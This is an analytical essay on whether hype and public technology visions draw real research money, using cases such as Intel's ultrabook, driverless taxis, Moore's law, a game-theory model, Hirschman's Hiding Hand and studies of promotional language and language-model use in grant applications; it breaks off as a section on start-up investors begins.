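# Hype and public visions as drivers of research investment: ultrabooks, autonomous cars and other cases

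## The claim and the terms it needs

Companies, governments and researchers often describe a technology in public before it works, and with more confidence than their results justify. Critics complain that these visions mislead people. Some historians and sociologists of technology reply that the visions also draw money and engineers to a problem, and that something of value remains even when the project misses its target. Two cases show why this view is tempting.

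In May 2011 Sean Maloney, an executive vice president at the chipmaker Intel, announced a new class of laptop, the ultrabook, at a trade show in Taipei. It would be less than 20 millimetres thick and sell at mainstream prices under $1,000, and Intel said it would make up 40 percent of consumer laptops by the end of 2012. The label faded, but thin laptops became ordinary. *Best Ultrabooks in 2025* (Hornby, 2025) says the word once meant a particular set of Intel standards but is now a watered-down term for premium laptops that are thin and light. In September 2019 the research firm IDC expected manufacturers to ship 80.0 million "ultraslim" laptops that year, against 73.0 million other notebooks and mobile workstations (EMSNow, *Demand for Thin and Light Designs Puts a Positive Outlook*, 2019).

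The other case is the driverless taxi. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until people would experience self-driving cars (Mountain View Voice, *governor visits google signs bill to ok driverless cars*, 2012). Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, first offered the general public rides with nobody at the wheel in 2020, around Phoenix. By September 2026 its service had reached 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026).

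The targets slipped, but the technologies exist anyway. We can't tell from the order of events whether the visions helped produce them. Thin laptops might have spread without Intel's campaign, and Google might have built its cars without publicizing them.

### Five steps

The case for useful hype is a chain of five claims, and any of them can fail even if the ones before it hold.

1. Visions raise attention. It would count against this if press coverage or searches were already climbing before the announcement, or climbed just as fast for similar technologies that nobody promoted.
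2. Attention brings extra money. The important word is "extra". Budgets that managers fixed before the publicity count against this step, and so does excitement that never reaches anyone with a budget.
3. Money becomes engineering. This fails where the money goes into advertising, acquisitions or higher pay for the same people doing the same work.
4. The engineering has lasting value. This fails if nobody uses the methods, parts or skills once the project ends, or if the product that eventually succeeds rests on something else.
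5. That value exceeds the costs. The costs include crashes, lost public trust, investors' losses and the research that went without funds. A technology can pass the first four steps and fail here.

Evidence for an early step is easy to mistake for evidence for the last one. In a short summary of their book *After Hype* (2026), the innovation scholars Pollock and Williams call hype a "resource" that organisations can learn to cultivate. One of their cases is Juvo, a financial technology start-up that first pitched a digital financial identity for people with little access to banks. The pitch failed to interest market gatekeepers. Juvo then recast itself as "financial identity as a service" to fit the categories that industry analysts use, and won the analysts' endorsement and a partnership with Mastercard. This is decent evidence for step 1 and for something close to step 2. But it only shows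 a benefit to Juvo, and step 5 concerns whether anyone else was better off. Pollock and Williams also warn that innovative firms may go unnoticed if they are bad at cultivating hype.

Usage figures need the same care. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports regulators' data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. The service is clearly real, but nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger, so even a large ride count doesn't measure net benefit.

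### Hype and its neighbours

Hype is publicity that raises expectations of a technology above what its demonstrated performance supports at the time. For example, Elon Musk told investors in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, when its cars still needed a driver who watched the road (CBS News, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*, 2019). Under this definition, a claim can be hype when it is made and still come true ten years later.

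Vision marketing is the public depiction of a future product or capability by those who gain if others invest in it. Intel's announcement closely fits this definition. Intel sells processors and needed laptop makers to design machines around them, and the chairman of one of those makers, ASUS, joined Maloney on stage with a thin laptop. Vision marketing is not always hype. The laptop on stage supported the claim that manufacturers could build such machines, but the 40 percent figure had no comparable support. Hype can also come from people with nothing to sell, such as an excitable reporter.

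A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen, and a forecaster can revise it without breaking a promise. In October 2012, for example, the research firm IHS iSuppli cut its forecast of that year's ultrabook shipments from 22 million to 10.3 million, according to eWeek's *Ultrabooks Failing When It Comes to Price* (2012).

A promise is more binding because it commits the speaker to solving a stated problem by a stated route, which lets other people check progress. In the same 2011 announcement, Intel promised that processors codenamed Haswell, planned for 2013, would halve the power that designers of mainstream laptops had to allow for. Engineers could measure whether the processors met that target. Hype widens a promise's audience and makes it sound urgent. It can also benefit from vagueness that would make a promise useless.

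In a speculative bubble, investors pay more for an asset than it can plausibly earn, many of them counting on a later buyer to pay even more, and then the price collapses. The standard example is the dotcom boom of the late 1990s, which Pollock and Williams call "hype in the wild". Every bubble involves hype, but hype can also fade without a crash, as it did with the ultrabook label.

Fraud means knowingly making a false statement about the present to get money. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, misled investors about what the company's blood-testing machines could already do, and in 2022 a US jury convicted her of defrauding them. If she had said only that the machines would do it one day, that would have been hype, and much harder to prosecute. The distinction is not sharp, because a confident date for a future product also implies something about the state of the work today.

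### Measuring a missed promise

Overshoot is the gap between what somebody promised and what they delivered. A promise can overshoot on date (how late), scope (what the thing can do, and where) and scale (how many).

These come apart. Brin's one-hand remark named no number of cars and no list of places. What he described did arrive, late, so the overshoot was in date alone. With the ultrabook it was mostly in scale. The first models went on sale in October 2011, in time for the holiday season that Intel had named, and they were thin. The shortfall was in how many people bought one. IHS iSuppli's figures are forecasts and not sales counts, but a research firm does not halve its forecast with three months of the year left for a product on course to take 40 percent of the market. (Price complicates this a little. IHS iSuppli thought ultrabooks cost too much, and anyone who treats "mainstream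 prices under $1,000" as part of the product could find some overshoot in scope as well.)

Musk's robotaxi prediction was too optimistic about when the cars would arrive, how many there would be and what they could do. He said that owners would send their own cars out to collect passengers autonomously. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists only partially automated features in its timeline for 2016 to 2025, and warns that even the highest level of automation available to consumers needs the driver's undivided attention.

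Overshoot in date can be hard to measure because accounts of the same prediction can differ. When Brin spoke at the signing of a California law on self-driving cars, reporters came away with different dates. Los Angeles Times' *Brown signs bill regulating self-driving cars in California* reported that the cars could be safe on public streets "within a handful of years", while MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reported that they would be commercially available within a decade. The Phoenix service of 2020 came three years late if the promise was five years, but two years early if it was ten and a taxi ride counts as "commercially available". A researcher could therefore justify coding the prediction as either kept or broken.

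The date when a technology arrives is also hard to pin down. Compton reported on 2 September 2026 that Waymo was gradually opening rides in San Diego and Tampa, where people had signed up for access. Six weeks later, on 14 October, Waymo invited anyone in those cities to hail a car (*From the road*, 2026).

### The hype cycle

The best-known description of how expectations change over time is the hype cycle, a curve with five phases. It comes from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy and when.

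The hype cycle begins with the innovation trigger, when a possible breakthrough and early demonstrations attract press interest, often before a usable product exists. At the peak of inflated expectations, early publicity produces some success stories, often alongside scores of failures. In the trough of disillusionment, trials disappoint, interest wanes and some suppliers fail. Investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products appear, and more firms pay for pilots as they better understand what the technology is good for. Mainstream adoption takes off in the last phase, the plateau of productivity.

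In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), the vertical axis measures expectations, and the horizontal axis relates them to the innovation's proven value over time. An innovation often takes three to five years to complete the cycle, but Gartner adds that some "fall off along the way", so the full curve describes those that survive.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

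Much of the argument about cars depends on the differences between levels of driving automation, which advertising tends to blur. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard the industry uses, defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), of which 2 and 4 matter most here.

Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system continuously steers and controls speed while the driver remains fully responsible for driving. Level 4 is driverless operation, which Waymo sells. The system does all the driving within limited service areas, where the car needs no human driver. Both descriptions follow NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*. Level 5 would remove the limits on where and when the system can drive.

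A handout from Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an organisation that explains the technology to the public, distinguishes level 2 from level 4 features by whether the person using them is driving. A person using a level 2 feature is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals and without steering. With a level 4 feature, they are not driving, even in the driver's seat, and the car will never require them to take over, according to PAVE (2026).

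The level depends on the role the designers gave the human, not on what the human actually does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. The level also does not measure how well the system drives. A level 2 system that goes thousands of miles without an error is still level 2, because somebody has to be ready for the next error. Until that error happens, a good level 2 system can feel much like a level 4 one from the driver's seat. This makes autonowashing, the practice of presenting driver assistance as driverless, a safety matter as well as a commercial one.

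### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the vision. Steps 1 and 2 depend on it entirely, but nobody observes it. MPR News reported that by the day Brin spoke in 2012, Google already had a dozen computer-controlled cars that had covered more than 300,000 miles. His remarks may have affected later investment, but they did not lead to the investment in those cars.

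Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign precedes $100 million of spending on a technology. Firms had already budgeted $60 million of it, and they took another $25 million from a neighbouring project. The campaign therefore added $40 million to this technology but only $15 million to research as a whole. The $25 million is displacement, meaning funding or attention that a hyped technology takes from other work. Hype can also displace attention alone. In the 1980s industrial robots dominated public and policy discussion of automation, while programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run factory machinery, drew far less notice and arguably changed more. Displacement is not always harmful, since the neighbouring project may have been the worse one, so each case has to be checked.

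Spillover is value from an investment that goes to people other than the investor. A start-up can go bankrupt while its engineers carry what they learned to their next employers, so an investor's loss does not by itself refute step 4. An investment can also harm people who had no stake in it, such as a pedestrian hit by a badly supervised autonomous car.

The most a vision could achieve depends on what is holding the technology back. In a coordination problem, each party would invest if it expected the others to, but none will invest alone. Thin laptops are roughly this kind of problem, because they need thin parts and a parts maker will not retool until somebody seems likely to order. A loud public commitment might be most of what is needed to solve it. In a research problem, nobody yet knows how to make the technology work, however many invest. Publicity can attract money for the research,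 but it cannot determine when the research will succeed. Driverless cars in 2012 were largely a research problem.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions, for instance that an announcement could prompt a group of firms to act when each is waiting for the others. It cannot show how often this happens or how much money is involved.

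Funding statistics can show how strongly hype and investment are linked, but promising technologies attract both talk and money, so the two will rise together even if neither causes the other. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning different versions of the same pitch to investors or reviewers. However, they usually measure a single decision with modest stakes, so they provide evidence about step 2 and not about the engineering ten years later.

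Studies that follow many technologies guard against counting only the successes if the researchers chose the technologies before the outcomes were known. But studies that include only hyped technologies have no unhyped ones for comparison. Case histories are the best evidence for steps 3 and 4 because they can trace specific funding to specific engineers and then to a part that is still in use. They are weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because each history happened only once. Historians also write mostly about technologies that left something behind.

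As for harm, experiments with drivers can establish that a product's name or advertising changes what people believe about it, or how closely they watch the road, but simulator studies cannot measure how many deaths result. Crash investigations document real harm in detail, but researchers cannot calculate a rate from them without knowing the miles driven, and the investigations seldom isolate the effect of marketing. Court records can show what a company knew when it made a claim. But a verdict resolves a legal question, and a settlement may leave even that question open.

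## Theories of how a public promise moves money and engineers

An announcement leads to development only if someone with a budget treats it as a reason to spend, and theorists explain why in different ways. Sociologists mostly point to obligation, because people who accept a promise find that others hold them to it. Economists look at what each investor expects the others to do. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that a promise must be exaggerated to work.

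### From promises to requirements

In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) gave the best-known version of the obligation account, arguing that people working on a technology turn promises about it into requirements. One round of this promise-requirement cycle has four steps, illustrated here with membranes, thin films that let some molecules through and block others.

1. Advocates make a general promise, for instance that membranes will separate liquids more cheaply than existing methods.
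2. Funders, customers and regulators who accept the promise turn it into something specific. "Cheaper separation" might become a film that passes a set volume of water per hour and lasts three years.
3. Engineers work towards these requirements, and the people paying them judge progress by milestones.
4. Advocates strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise in light of the results, and a new round begins.

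The second step, in which the promise becomes a requirement, has most of the effect because a customer or funder will ask about a requirement, while anyone can ignore a general promise. A manager who privately thinks little of membranes may still have to explain why the company has no membrane project.

Van Lente studied the process at three levels. At the chemical company AKZO, he followed a single research project and found that expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. He then looked at membrane technology as a whole, where a community formed around a technology that was still only a possibility. He used the worldwide race for high-definition television to illustrate a general cultural faith in technology. Protection like that at AKZO can be useful because most new technologies work badly at first and need some shelter from pressure for quick returns, but it can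 also keep a hopeless project alive.

In *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012), van Lente attributed three functions to hype. It provides legitimacy, which helps a manager defend spending on something unproven. It gives direction by picking out one route when engineers could plausibly try several. It also helps coordination, because suppliers, users and regulators can work out from a shared picture of the future what each of them is supposed to contribute. Legitimacy matters most for step 2 of the five-step claim, where attention has to bring extra money, and direction matters most for step 3, where the money has to turn into engineering work. The drawback of direction is that a field that agrees on one route neglects the others.

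Like other case histories, van Lente's leave the counterfactual open.

### Moore's law as a self-fulfilling expectation

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank will fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Self-fulfilling prophecies about technology are usually hopeful.

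The standard technological example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, drew a graph with five points and predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would keep doubling every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. The forecast was quite accurate.

Belief in the forecast could plausibly have helped it come true, because a change to one step in chip manufacturing forces changes to the steps before and after it, often at other companies. The historian Cyrus Mody, writing in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, adds that chip makers handed much of their long-range research to equipment vendors, universities and governments, none of which can fully see what the others are doing. A common target partly solves this problem, because a maker of etching tools and a maker of light-sensitive chemicals can both aim at the same future generation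 of chips without knowing each other's plans.

The industry eventually set out its targets in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which had benchmarks for almost every part of the manufacturing process. Intel, the firm that gained most, had pushed for this. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other corporations developed the materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily and established the roadmaps. On this account, Moore's law was vision marketing, and apparently very successful. Mody observes that even chief executives feel locked in, because they believe their collaborators and competitors are locked in too.

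There are good reasons to doubt that belief explains all of this. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick 2006) describes the law as a series of different laws that replaced one another. Moore changed the doubling time to about two years in 1975, and the density of memory chips doubled roughly every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. A target that people adjust to fit the results will look accurate whether or not anybody follows it. Moore also told Mollick that he doubted anybody was planning a business around the 1975 version.

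Competition is a rival explanation for the steady pace. When chip makers were developing 64-kilobit memory chips, most American firms also tried to introduce techniques meant for the next generation, and ran late. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that a delay by the few American producers would once have postponed the whole generation, but now it let competitors take the market. A firm facing such competitors hurries whether or not it believes in Moore's law. Some writers, including Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, go further and argue that the pace is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to change it.

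The roadmaps probably helped suppliers plan, since interdependent firms need a common date and Intel thought the effort worthwhile. But Moore's law is weak evidence that hype works, because for most of its history chips already on sale supported the trend, and the American firms that aimed too far ahead lost out.

### A game with three suppliers

A small model helps show what a vision can change. Three suppliers each make one part of a new product. Investing costs each supplier 10. Each earns 25 if all three invest and the technology works, and nothing otherwise. If p is a supplier's estimate of the chance that both others will invest, and s is the chance that the technology works, the supplier's expected profit is 25ps − 10, so investing makes sense when ps is above 0.4.

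| Chance the technology works (s) | Chance both others invest (p) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −6.25 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −2.5 |

The first two rows describe a pure coordination problem, like the one with thin laptops. Everybody knows the product can work, but at p = 0.3 nobody invests, which confirms each supplier's low expectations of the others. When a large customer announces the product on stage, p rises to 0.5. All three suppliers then invest, and each makes a profit of 15. The announcement may have no solid basis at the time, but it comes true because the suppliers believe it.

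The announcement has to be public. A private letter to each supplier would do less, because each supplier needs to know that the others have heard the news and that they know everyone else has heard it too. The announcement also has to persuade every supplier. If only two invest, they lose 10 each, which is worse than if the customer had announced nothing.

Persuading everyone gets harder as the product gets more complicated. Even if each of ten other suppliers is 90 percent likely to invest, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten do is only about 35 percent, which is below the 40 percent the supplier needs.

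The last two rows describe a research problem. At s = 0.3 a supplier loses money on average even when it is certain the others will invest, so no announcement about the others' plans can make the investment profitable. A promoter could still get the money by exaggerating s. If the suppliers come to believe that s is 0.9 and p is 0.5, each expects a profit of 1.25 and invests. Their true expected loss is 2.5 each, or 7.5 in total.

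The most important difference between the two problems is that people can make a false belief about whether others will invest come true by acting on it, but they usually can't do this with a false belief about whether a technology works. There are exceptions because s is not always fixed. Ten teams may find a solution that one would miss, and if the extra effort raised s above 0.4, the technology would become worth backing for a supplier sure of its partners. But the required physics or software may also be twenty years away.

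Suppliers can handle a research problem more cheaply by working in stages. Suppose each pays 2 towards a trial that reveals whether the technology works, and they build the full product only if it does. Three times in ten they go on to make 15 each, so the expected profit is 0.3 × 15 − 2, or 2.5. The investment is now worth making without any exaggeration, even though the odds are as poor as before. Start-up investors who release money in rounds reason in a similar way. This approach depends on stopping when the trial fails, which is harder for a company that has already announced a launch date.

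### When a private loss is a social gain

The suppliers expect to lose 7.5, but other people may benefit from their work. If the project leaves behind test methods and trained engineers worth 12 to outsiders, whether or not the product works, society's expected gain is 4.5, although the suppliers would have done better to stay out. This is a sound but limited argument that hype is useful.

Counting the work that a hyped project displaces can turn the gain into a loss. The 10 that each supplier pays covers what its engineers and equipment could have earned elsewhere, but not the benefits that outsiders would have received from that other work. If those benefits were worth 6, the gain of 4.5 becomes a loss of 1.5. Anyone who counts the spillovers from a hyped project therefore also has to count those from the work it replaced, which are much harder to see because that work was never done.

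A large spillover is an argument for doing the research, but it doesn't by itself justify misleading the people who pay for it. A government that foresaw the 12 could offer the three suppliers a combined subsidy of 8. The suppliers would then expect a small profit and invest with accurate information. Defenders of hype can reply that governments rarely foresee spillovers and that voters dislike paying for probable failures. They may be right, but hype is then a substitute for better funding, and its costs fall on whoever believed it.

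### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought ignorance could help projects succeed. In his view, planners tend to underestimate both how hard a project will be and how inventively people will respond when it goes wrong, and the two errors roughly cancel. Because the difficulties are hidden, cautious people start projects they would otherwise refuse, and human ingenuity then rescues them. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2016) summarises it as a mechanism that gets a risk-averse person to take risks.

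Suppose planners expect a dam to cost 100 and bring benefits of 130. It will actually cost 150, and they would never begin if they knew that. On Hirschman's account, they begin, run into trouble, and find uses for the dam that nobody had thought of. These uses raise the benefits to 190, so the public gains 40. But his argument does not guarantee the extra benefits. If the benefits come to only 90, the planners' ignorance has cost the public 60.

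Hirschman drew his principle from eleven projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein studied a much larger sample and concluded that the bad outcome, which they call the Malevolent Hiding Hand, is common and that Hirschman's version is the exception. Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, also found that the data do not support Hirschman, and argued that ignorance leads people to start projects they should not have.

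*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, a later study described in ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, supports the same conclusion with data on 2,062 public projects completed in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. Projects with large average cost overruns tended to have large average benefit shortfalls. If Hirschman were right, their benefits would tend to exceed the forecast instead.

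This is strong evidence against the Hiding Hand as a general rule, but weaker evidence that each project was a mistake, because a project can miss both forecasts and still be worthwhile. A railway that planners expected to cost 100 and return 200 may cost 140 and return 170. The sample also consists of projects such as bridges, dams, roads and power plants. Other people may learn more from a failed research programme than from an expensive bridge, and a comparison of forecast and actual benefits could easily miss that. But the claim that new technologies are an exception needs evidence, and Hirschman's eleven projects don't provide any.

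### Social bubbles

The social bubble hypothesis concerns groups of enthusiasts, whereas Hirschman was interested in planners. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, trace it to a framework by the physicist Didier Sornette, in which imitation, herding and spontaneous cooperation reinforce one another. Each person's enthusiasm makes the next person more confident, until the group commits far more to a project than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Sornette and his colleague Monika Gisler see this as a driver of innovation. On their view, some projects that promise a lot to society but too little to any one participant go ahead only because the participants get carried away.

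In the three-supplier game, a social bubble raises everyone's estimates of both p and s. It can therefore solve a coordination problem and lead people into a research problem at the same time, and those involved may be unable to tell which is happening.

Gisler and Sornette's best-known examples are the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project. The main objection is that both succeeded. A fair test would take every project that attracted similar commitment and count how many left something valuable. Apollo also can't show what remains when a project misses its target, because astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, within President Kennedy's deadline. And the government that paid for it had its own reasons to spend, since it was competing with the Soviet Union.

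### Why enthusiasm can collapse suddenly

In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) uses xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, to illustrate van Lente's explanation for sudden collapses in confidence. As problems with a technology mount, its advocates have to sound more positive to keep their backers. Eventually they can no longer keep this up, and confidence falls all at once.

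In the 1990s a member of the British body that oversaw xenotransplantation thought it was imminent, with only one form of organ rejection left to overcome. Expectations of huge benefits also helped justify severe experiments on monkeys, though another member later said that people had often grossly overestimated those benefits. The animal studies were going badly, and the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the British firm doing the work, almost overnight, as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

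Hashemi and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that enthusiasm can also collapse when nobody is hiding anything. The model has a public pool of opinions about a new technology, each starting out enthusiastic. Experts take opinions from the pool one at a time, always the one that has waited longest. The expert replaces it with a fresh enthusiastic opinion if it is still enthusiastic, and discards it if it has turned sceptical. In the simplest version, an opinion turns sceptical after waiting for a fixed time T, which represents how long people take to discover the technology's flaws. The size of the pool measures the excitement.

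At first the pool is small, so experts reach every opinion before it can turn sceptical. As the pool grows, opinions wait longer, and eventually they start turning sceptical before an expert reaches them. Sceptical opinions still count towards the total while they wait, so excitement keeps rising after the doubts have begun. Then the experts reach an unbroken run of sceptical opinions and discard them one after another.

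Suppose 10 new opinions arrive each month, the experts can handle 50 a month, and T is six months. The pool grows by 10 a month and holds 300 opinions after two and a half years. An opinion that joins then will wait six months and turn sceptical. By the time the experts reach it, three years after the start, the pool has grown to 360. From then on, 50 opinions leave each month and 10 arrive, so the pool shrinks by 40 a month and loses 300 in seven and a half months.

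If the experts could handle only 15 opinions a month, the pool would shrink by 5 a month, half as fast as it grew. Under these rules, the pool shrinks faster than it grew only when experts work through opinions more than twice as fast as new ones arrive.

The model also has no term for how good the technology is. Opinions turn negative because of their age, so a good invention would suffer the same collapse as a worthless one. Hashemi and colleagues deliberately leave out technical progress, and they do not fit the model to data. Delayed scepticism is enough to produce a crash in the model, but this does not establish that any particular crash happened this way.

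These explanations suggest different remedies. Rules that force advocates to publish bad results would bring the bad news out earlier if advocates are concealing it, but faster testing would help more if people simply need time to find the flaws. In the model, the fall equals the time to discovery, T, multiplied by the rate at which experts work, so halving T halves the fall. Hashemi and colleagues found that investors who try to spot the peak as it happens must accept a later warning if they want fewer false alarms.

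### What theory alone cannot settle

It is rarely possible to tell from a graph of expectations which explanation is right. In *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, Campani and Vaglio (2014) produced a curve much like Gartner's without assuming that anyone loses faith in the technology. They assumed that the number of scientific papers published each year on a new subject rises and then falls as the field fills up. Patents start later and depend on all the knowledge accumulated so far, so they rise and level off. Added together, the two can produce a peak, a dip and a plateau. When they applied this to organic light-emitting diodes, a technology used in displays, the papers and patents each followed roughly the expected pattern, but the dip did not appear because the patents had followed too soon after the papers. A dip in another field could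 therefore mean that investors are disappointed, or that a healthy technology is moving from research to patenting.

The three-supplier game has a similar limitation. To apply it to a real announcement, we would need to know what suppliers believed about each other and about the technology before and after they heard it. Companies rarely record such beliefs, let alone publish them, and executives who recall them years later already know the outcome. Theory also can't determine the value of the spillovers or of the work that people gave up. Depending on those values, the same exaggerated promise could benefit the public or waste engineers' time.

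## Statistics and experiments on funding decisions

Grant agencies and investors record whom they funded and how much they paid, so researchers can check whether people who use more ambitious language get more money. These studies usually measure the language but not its accuracy. An applicant who calls a method "revolutionary" may be right, so most of this evidence is about bold wording in general, whether or not it is hype.

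### Promotional words in grant applications

Most of the research on grants relies on one list of 139 adjectives, including "novel", "crucial" and "unprecedented". Millar, Batalo and Budgell compiled it for *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (2022) from 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. They found the adjectives whose frequency changed between 1985 and 2020, then read sample sentences to see which adjectives applicants used to promote their work.

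In 1985, 72 percent of the abstracts contained at least one of these words, and by 2020, 97 percent did. The words' combined frequency roughly doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words. The study's often-quoted increase of 1,378 percent is an average of the separate increases for the 130 words that became more common, and a few words that were rare in 1985 dominate it. "Sustainable" appeared once that year, and its frequency then rose by 25,157 percent.

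Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications, so they could not tell whether promotional words helped applicants win funding. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers both funded and rejected applications. The sample has 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. It also has 2,649 to the NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields in the US, all from one university. In a typical application, about one word in a hundred was promotional.

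They then estimated the chance of funding, allowing for the applicant's age, gender, publications and previous grants, and for features of the text such as its length and readability. At Novo Nordisk, the chance rose from 11 percent for applications with the fewest promotional words to 21 percent for those with the most. On the same estimates, the chance for an applicant who used promotional words twice as often as usual would rise from about 15 percent to about 20 percent. The NIH and NSF applications showed a similar but less certain pattern.

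*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) covers only medical research, with 2,439 applications to the NIH and 9,096 to Novo Nordisk. At both funders, one more promotional word per hundred was associated with about 50 percent higher odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). But promotional words made up 0.93 percent of funded NIH applications and 0.89 percent of rejected ones, a difference of about three words in an application of average length. The percentage gap at Novo Nordisk was the same size, or about one word. A small average gap can hide a larger effect at the extremes, but a count of promotional words clearly does little to distinguish funded applications from rejected ones. The applicants' academic records and earlier grants explained far more.

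All four people who wrote the first study also worked on the second, and both studies used Novo Nordisk applications from 2015 to 2022, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Why good proposals would produce the same pattern

Suppose reviewers ignore adjectives. They receive 200 strong applications and 200 weak ones, and fund 26 percent of the strong and 6 percent of the weak. Researchers with strong ideas tend to write more confidently, so 150 of the strong applications use bold language, compared with 50 of the weak ones.

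| Wording | Strong applications | Weak applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 150 | 50 | 42 | 21% |
| Plain | 50 | 150 | 22 | 11% |

These invented numbers reproduce the Novo Nordisk result exactly, although in this example the wording affected nobody's decision. Allowing for an applicant's past success reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a researcher with an excellent record can have a good idea one year and a poor one the next.

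Peng and colleagues argue that promotional words reflect real merit. They scored each Novo Nordisk proposal's novelty by how unusual its combination of references was, and proposals with more promotional words scored higher. Funded projects with more of these words also led to papers in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's articles. The average impact factor was 6.9 for projects with the typical share of promotional words and up to 8.6 for those with twice that share. Many of the papers were too recent for Peng and colleagues to count citations to the papers themselves. If promotional words go with better research, reviewers could have been responding to the research, which weakens the case that the words brought the money.

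However, the novelty score did not predict funding, so reviewers were probably not rewarding that kind of novelty. They may have been rewarding sounder plans or more convincing early results, neither of which the researchers measured.

The word list is also imprecise. Millar and colleagues included an adjective if more than 30 percent of its uses were promotional, so many uses of a listed word can be neutral. For example, "international" is on the list, but an applicant planning a trial in six countries has good reason to use it. Peng and colleagues got similar results after dropping up to a fifth of the words at random, which suggests that scattered errors in the list matter little. This test does not rule out bias from words that good projects are especially likely to need. *Hype or not?* (Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, 2025) has since set out rules for judging whether a word is promotional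 in its own sentence, and used the resulting judgments to train software to do the same.

An experiment could separate the effect of promotional language from that of scientific merit by changing an application's words but not its science. Peng and colleagues made such changes by computer, replacing promotional words in NIH and NSF applications with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique". They then used a language model trained on scientific text to score how positive each version sounded. When they replaced every promotional word, about nine in ten applications scored as less positive.

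But no reviewer read the altered applications, so the experiment shows only that software trained on people's ratings of tone rates promotional words as positive. If reviewers fund proposals because they sound positive, the tone score should account for at least part of the link between promotional words and funding. When the researchers put both measures into one analysis, the words still predicted funding and the tone score did not. The score may be too crude, since the people who labelled the training sentences often disagreed. Qiu and colleagues call for real causal tests, including experiments.

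### Grant language since ChatGPT

Applicants can now use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to produce polished and confident prose that until recently took some effort or skill. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted words and phrases that such models overuse in 221,425 funded abstracts from the NIH, the NSF and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Their frequency rose 27 percent at the NIH and more than 50 percent at the other two after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It has recently fallen at the NSF and UKRI, perhaps because newer models use these words and phrases less.

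Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained confidential applications from two US universities, including rejected ones. They compared applications by the same researcher to remove the effect of lasting differences in ability. At the NIH, applications with high estimated use of language models were about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed than those with low use. They found no significant difference at the NSF. Qian and colleagues do not treat the NIH result as causal, and an alternative explanation is that researchers may take more trouble, including with software, over the applications they think most likely to win.

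Applications with more language-model use also resembled the agency's recent awards more closely. To test whether writing style explained this, the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten versions were about as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the ideas had become more alike.

In the Novo Nordisk data, most of which predates ChatGPT, proposals with more promotional words tended to be more unusual, whereas proposals written with help from language models now tend to be more ordinary. The two teams measured originality differently, so the results do not conflict. But they make it unsafe to assume that reviewers can still infer as much about an idea from confident wording.

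### Disruptive visions and start-up investors

Investors have more freedom than grant reviewers because they can decide how much to invest as well as whether to invest. In *Do Disruptive Visions Pay Off?* (2018), Van Balen, Tarakci and Sood found that bold visions affect these two decisions in opposite directions.

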